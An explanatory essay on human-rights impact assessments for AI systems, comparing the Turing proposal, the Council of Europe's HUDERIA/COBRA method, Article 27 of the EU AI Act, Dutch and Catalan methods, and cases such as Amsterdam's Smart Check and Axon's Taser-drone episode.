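The 2021 Turing proposal suggests five goals to start from: safety, accountability, fairness, explainability, and the quality and protection of data. Dignity is not one of them, so the benefits team might study confusion, humiliation, instrumentalisation and worthlessness, then find no obvious heading for the results. It could add dignity as a sixth goal, since the list is only a starting point. Or it could divide the results among the existing goals, which would suit critics who want to replace the word "dignity" with something more specific.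 Access to a human adviser would fit under accountability, for example, but humiliation does not fit well under any of the five.

Either way, the team needs claims that someone can check. "The chatbot respects dignity" is too vague, but the team could support "Claimants understand that they are dealing with a machine" with its test results, including those for people who read poorly or are in distress. A screenshot of the notice would show only that the office displayed it.

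In the institute's example of weak evidence, a team claims that the people affected approved its design. The team had only sent them letters about the plans, given them a week to object, and counted everyone who did not reply as having agreed.

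## Official impact assessments in use today

The Council of Europe kept the outline of the Turing proposal but dropped its formula and its instructions to stop. The Council's AI committee adopted the resulting method, HUDERIA, on 28 November 2024. The Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines that method with its first set of practical materials, COBRA (context-based risk analysis), which the member governments approved in February 2026.

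HUDERIA is voluntary. Unlike the Turing proposal, it is "not a means for implementing the Framework Convention", according to the Council, and the COBRA materials set no minimum standards. A government or company may use all of it, change the order of the steps, or use only one part.

### How HUDERIA works

The benefits office with the chatbot would go through four elements:

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The team describes the chatbot, works through a list of risk factors, notes which rights the chatbot could affect, and decides how much more work the project needs.
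2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team considers whether and how to involve claimants, and what its own members are likely to overlook.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The team examines how each harm could come about and judges its scale, scope, reversibility and probability.
4. **Mitigation plan.** The team decides how to avoid, reduce or repair each harm, who is responsible for doing so, and how claimants can seek a remedy.

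The team reviews its answers when the chatbot or its surroundings change. HUDERIA has no assurance case, so the team does not have to set out its evidence claim by claim for outsiders.

COBRA lists 34 risk factors, about half as many as the 66 questions in the Turing proposal. COBRA's factors are mostly open questions with short explanations, so a team can't just tick "not applicable", though it can still write something vague. Some of the examples could mislead a team in a hurry. The Council illustrates short-term effects with a municipal chatbot that answers tenants' questions about "rent arrears, eviction notices and complaint procedures", but a tenant who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer could lose her home.

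The Council of Europe does not supply a formula for measuring risk under HUDERIA. It lets public authorities or project teams choose between calculations, risk matrices and written judgements. This avoids adding up labels that cannot meaningfully be added, but two organisations could both say they had used HUDERIA after measuring risk in incompatible ways.

The Council improved on the 2021 scoring by including reversibility and probability in both the risk analysis and the later assessment. It also suggests that a method for combining the factors could account for grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many. Under such a method, a possible death among a few hundred claimants in crisis would count even if the chatbot served the other users well.

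### What remains of dignity and life

The Turing proposal had separate questions on confusion, humiliation, instrumentalisation and worthlessness. COBRA has one area of concern for dignity, "Physical and mental integrity and human dignity", the first of 17. Its examples of risk include systems that "dehumanise and objectify individuals" or manipulate them, so it retains instrumentalisation most clearly of the four. Job displacement is now in the area on labour, where the Council does not mention a person's sense of worth.

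Dignity also comes up under a risk factor on systems with "a high level of automation or operational 'autonomy'" (C.5.1). The team considers what could go wrong in interactions "not fully mediated by human control". The Council warns of "illusory" oversight, in which a person nominally supervises a task that the machine largely carries out. An official who approves two hundred computer-generated refusals a day would fit this description. A team that finds this problem does not have to stop, whereas the Turing proposal would have required it to stop if no human could control a potentially harmful system.

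The right to life appears among the legal provisions on integrity and dignity, not in an area of its own. The Council cites the articles on life in the ICCPR and the European Convention, but not the one in the EU Charter. It writes that "in some countries" human-rights protections may include investigations in life-threatening situations. This wording is oddly cautious, since the Council's own court in Strasbourg requires all 46 member states to investigate potentially unlawful deaths.

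Another list matches sectors with areas of concern, and its gaps are more serious. For vehicle manufacturing and transport infrastructure, the Council suggests physical liberty and security, equality and the environment, but not the area that contains the right to life. A team designing a driverless car could follow the list without asking whether the car might kill someone. The area is also missing for communication services, which matters if a company regards its chatbot as one. It is included for public employers but not for private ones, although mood-reading software raises the same concerns about dignity in a private call centre as in a ministry. The Council calls the list illustrative, and a careful team would fill the gaps, but a team able to do that would have little need for the list.

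COBRA focuses more on the people who operate a system. Under C.3.1, the team considers whether the system could put staff under excessive surveillance or stress, or erode their professional autonomy. ALLAI raised this point in 2021.

### Disclosure, refusal and the decision to stop

The right to know that one is dealing with a machine has almost disappeared from the assessment. In the area on children, the Council notes that they are less capable of understanding that they are "interacting with a machine rather than with a human being". Adults also have trouble telling the difference, as the experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 showed. None of the 34 risk factors covers whether a chatbot tells people that it is a machine, although one concerns the information people receive about profiling and attempts to steer their behaviour.

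COBRA has no question about whether claimants can refuse the AI system. Under B.1.1, the team considers "other approaches besides building the AI system", but these are options for the office, not the claimant. COBRA retains human review, as the Framework Convention did. For systems that make or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights, the team considers whether a person can review or override those decisions.

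At the end of the risk analysis, the team decides whether to go ahead, using what the Council calls "zero questions". These cover whether AI suits the problem, whether existing methods would work better, whether the effects would be fair, whether the data and staff are adequate, and how someone might misuse the system. The Council gives two grounds for stopping: the risks outweigh the benefits, or using the system would be incompatible with respect for human rights. The second ground could rule out even a very useful system, which fits the view that dignity is inviolable. But the zero questions are meant for weighing risks and benefits, and the Council gives little guidance on recognising incompatibility.

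| Point | Turing proposal (2021) | HUDERIA with COBRA (2024–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on risk factors | 66 | 34 |
| Dignity | Four harms, each with its own questions | One area, shared with integrity; also mentioned under automation |
| Life | One pair of questions, shared with integrity | Cited among the legal provisions on integrity and dignity |
| Numerical scores | Fixed formula | Optional, with no formula |
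| Telling people they face a machine | Condition for going ahead if the interaction could harm dignity or integrity | Mentioned only for children |
| Refusal with a human alternative | Condition for going ahead if the interaction could harm dignity or integrity | No question |
| What can stop a project | Particular answers, such as having no legal basis | The team's overall judgement |

Much of this reflects the treaty negotiations. Governments that had declined to create a right to refuse AI were unlikely to reintroduce one through a questionnaire. This approach also makes HUDERIA easier to fit into other risk management systems, which was one of the Council's aims. The Council had not yet published its materials on stakeholder engagement when it released COBRA in April 2026, so it may still add more detail.

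### Article 27 of the AI Act

Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, some deployers must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, if they use AI for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk. It also covers anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. The current text appears in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*.

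A public ambulance service that uses AI to rank emergency calls would have to do an assessment, because emergency triage is on the list. A welfare office that uses a chatbot to judge eligibility for benefits would also have to do one, but an office that uses a chatbot only to explain the application form probably would not. A private company that screens job applicants with AI is exempt unless it provides a public service.

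Article 27's scope is poorly suited to protecting the right to life. It exempts AI used in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. It also leaves out systems that count as high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot. Product-safety law still applies to the robot, and its manufacturer must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But the hospital does not have to write an Article 27 assessment of the robot's risks to patients.

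The assessment has six parts:

- how the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention dignity or life. Both are fundamental rights under the EU Charter, so a deployer should consider them, but it has to make that connection itself. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* argues that Article 27 provides for an assessment of rights only indirectly, because its central requirement is to describe risks of harm. This is a bigger problem for dignity than for life, since a death is plainly a harm. If a system treats a claimant as a mere suspect but she still gets her money on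 time, an office that looked only for measurable harm would record nothing.

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the official template. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote it with help from FRA, the EU's rights agency, and followed the structure of Article 27. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission is looking for deployers to test the draft on their systems. Once the template is final, deployers must use it and send the completed form to the national market surveillance authority. The duty applies from 2 December 2027, so no deployer has yet had to complete an assessment under Article 27.

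Deployers must update the information when it goes out of date. They may reuse parts of a data-protection assessment or refer to it. This saves work but could encourage them to treat every right as a matter of privacy. Article 27 does not require deployers to wait for the authority's approval or to abandon a system whose risks turn out to be too high.

### The Dutch assessment and Mantelero's method

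Some public bodies have done such assessments for years. Utrecht University developed the Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the interior ministry in 2021. A group that might include a lawyer, a data scientist and the manager who wants the system discusses the reasons for it, the data and model it will use, and how staff will act on its results. In the last part, the group identifies which rights the system would affect and how seriously. They then ask whether the system would achieve its aim, whether a less harmful method would do, and whether the aim justifies the remaining harm.

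This follows the reasoning that judges use for qualified rights, such as privacy. For dignity or the right to life, the final question can be misleading, because no aim is good enough to justify treating a person as a mere object. The team should settle whether the system would treat anyone that way before weighing anything.

The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero has developed a method that rates the impact on each right separately. He and Samantha Esposito demonstrated an early version in 2021 on Hello Barbie, a talking doll that sent children's speech to a server and chose a scripted reply. They assessed the risks to data protection, to freedom of thought and to the child's psychological and physical safety, and suggested ways to reduce them. The doll had been on sale years earlier, so the assessment had no effect on the product.

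The Catalan data-protection authority, APDCAT, later worked with Mantelero on a version for real projects. It published cases on predicting which students might drop out, managing staff, planning cancer treatment from medical images, and providing a voice assistant for elderly people. For each right, the team rates four things:

1. how probable the harm is;
2. how many of the people concerned it could reach;
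3. how grave it would be;
4. how much effort it would take to overcome.

The team uses tables of categories to combine probability and reach into a likelihood, and gravity and effort into a severity. It then combines likelihood and severity into a level of risk for that right, chooses measures to reduce the risk, and rates the risk again. The authority released free software for the method in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

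*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) adapts the method for EU-funded research. Researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels, without numerical scores, and do not average the results across rights (Rijo, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, 2026). This is an advantage over the Turing proposal, in which the general advice depends on the highest score. If a care robot poses a high risk to life and a moderate risk to dignity, each result remains visible and needs its own response. The guidance also has separate questionnaires for researchers and for the ethics experts who review their projects, so someone outside the team checks the answers.

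Mantelero's method still depends on judgement. Rating a humiliation "medium" instead of "2" does not help two teams agree on how grave it is. Published cases can help more, because teams can compare their reasoning with them.

### Do assessments change anything?

Formal impact assessments that ended an AI project because of dignity or the right to life are hard to find. Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for further investigation, because of discrimination. The city had spent several years developing the model. It tested the model for bias, corrected what it found, and consulted a council of benefit claimants and their advocates, who opposed the project. The city still ran a live trial in 2023, in which the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

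The model had looked fair in earlier tests on old data, so it would have gone ahead with only a desk assessment. The claimants' opposition had not stopped it, but the trial did, because it produced evidence that the city could not easily explain away.

Google commissioned the consultancy BSR to assess the human-rights risks of its software for recognising celebrities in videos. After the assessment in 2019, Google limited the software to a narrow set of celebrities and approved customers, and let celebrities opt out. The opt-out is a small example of a right to refuse, though the main concerns were privacy and misuse, not dignity.

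In 2022 the AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced that it would develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board was reviewing the ethics of a product, not conducting a rights assessment, but the episode shows that an adverse opinion may achieve little if it is only advisory.

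In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using, and six failed its basic requirements. In 2024 it asked 70 central government organisations about their use of AI. They reported 433 systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half. Utrecht University's *FRAIA in Action* (2024) draws on 15 assessments at Dutch public bodies. These show that officials can complete the process, but not that it prevents harm, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same projects without it.

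Organisations also tend to look for the risks they already know. FRA (2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Riehle (2026) notes in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* that the AI systems involved were for sensitive fields such as education, policing and public benefits. Many of the organisations did not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically, and were more familiar with data protection and discrimination than with other rights. This is a reason to name dignity and life on impact assessment forms instead of relying on people to remember them.

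An impact assessment can look thorough and still rest on a bad assumption. South Wales Police had written a data-protection assessment of its facial recognition system before it was sued in the *Bridges* case. The Court of Appeal found the assessment deficient because the force had assumed that it was not violating anyone's right to privacy, and so had failed to deal with the fact that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where.

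### Who checks the assessors?

The civil-society organisations Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law had warned about most of this while CAHAI was still at work. In a public consultation, 81 per cent of respondents had supported impact assessments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, more than supported audits or certification. The two organisations' *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights* welcomed the idea but warned that an assessment does not hold anyone to account by itself, because an organisation can ignore the resulting document or use it to justify what it wanted to do anyway.

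They borrowed a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An organisation is accountable if it must explain itself to a *forum*, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. A benefits office that assesses its own chatbot and files the result has no forum. To create one, Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law made four main demands:

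- A public body should examine each assessment and be able to demand changes to the system.
- Assessors should be independent, or at least work with outside experts, and have access to the design and training data.
- The people affected should have real power in the process, such as votes or a veto.
- Organisations should publish the results in registers, in the languages of the communities concerned, and even put paper copies in libraries.

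HUDERIA meets none of these demands in full. Stakeholder engagement and publication of the findings are both optional. Article 27 comes closer to meeting the first demand, because an authority receives the completed form. But it does not require an independent assessor, and the Act's recitals only suggest that deployers could involve affected groups and outside experts. Banks do not have to publish anything about their assessments, while public authorities must put a summary of their findings in an EU database, where entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.

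Enforcement is also uncertain. Article 27 is not on the AI Act's list of duties whose breach can bring a large fine, so the penalty for failing to do an assessment will depend on national law.

Later critics have added practical objections. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that existing assessments cover one right or a group of related rights, such as data protection or disability equality, but Article 27 seems to require a review of every right a system might affect. Few local councils employ anyone with that range of expertise. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) warns against treating the assessment as a "one-off compliance document". It recommends that organisations track errors and complaints, update the assessment when the model or supplier changes, and give regulators, workers' representatives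 and affected communities enough information to test the safeguards.

Defenders of a lighter approach have some reasonable arguments. The Council of Europe does not want HUDERIA to be onerous for low-risk systems, and a public body that had to approve every assessment would soon have a backlog. The people who build a system also know it best and can still change it easily. An outside assessor who arrives at the end may write a better report, but the product may be worse because it is harder to change by then. FRA argues that assessing fundamental rights leads to better-performing technology, which would give organisations a reason to do it properly. That benefit is easier to see for a model with biased results than for one that works well but humiliates people.

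A veto for affected people is the hardest demand to justify. If some claimants hate the benefits chatbot and others depend on it because they cannot phone during office hours, it isn't clear who should hold the veto. A duty to consult affected people and answer their objections in public would be easier to justify.

Canada has required federal departments to publish the results of their algorithmic impact assessments since its directive on automated decisions took effect. The assessment questionnaire assigns each system to one of four levels, and a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels. The departments still assess themselves, but outsiders can see the answers and complain about them. An organisation could publish its conclusions about dignity and life while leaving out genuine trade secrets.

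Some critics have tried to make the existing duty work. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* takes deployers, especially public authorities, through a five-phase assessment. A public body can use it to do more than Article 27 requires.

### What the leading developers publish

None of the leading AI developers routinely publishes an assessment of its models against the right to life, dignity and the other rights in the Universal Declaration or the EU Charter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish safety reports on their main models, often called system cards or model cards. These cover several threats to life without calling them that, including the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon or responds badly to a suicidal user. OpenAI has also tested whether its models encourage users to depend on them emotionally,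 which is related to some concerns about dignity.

The reports concentrate on what a model can do and how it behaves in tests. They contain much less about the employee whose manager uses the model to monitor her, or the claimant who cannot reach a human being because the model handles the claim. Developers do not know every use of a general-purpose model, so they can reasonably expect deployers to assess their own uses. But Article 27 covers only some deployers, and they depend on the developer for much of the information they need.

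Meta has published annual reports since 2022 summarising its human-rights work across the company. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories with the most powerful models consider risks to fundamental rights when looking for large-scale dangers. They report to the AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only if this helps assess or reduce the risks.

Some of the principles Anthropic published in 2023 for training its model Claude came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including one that favoured responses supporting life, liberty and personal security. This training may make the model safer, but it does not show how the model affects the lives and dignity of the people who have to deal with it.
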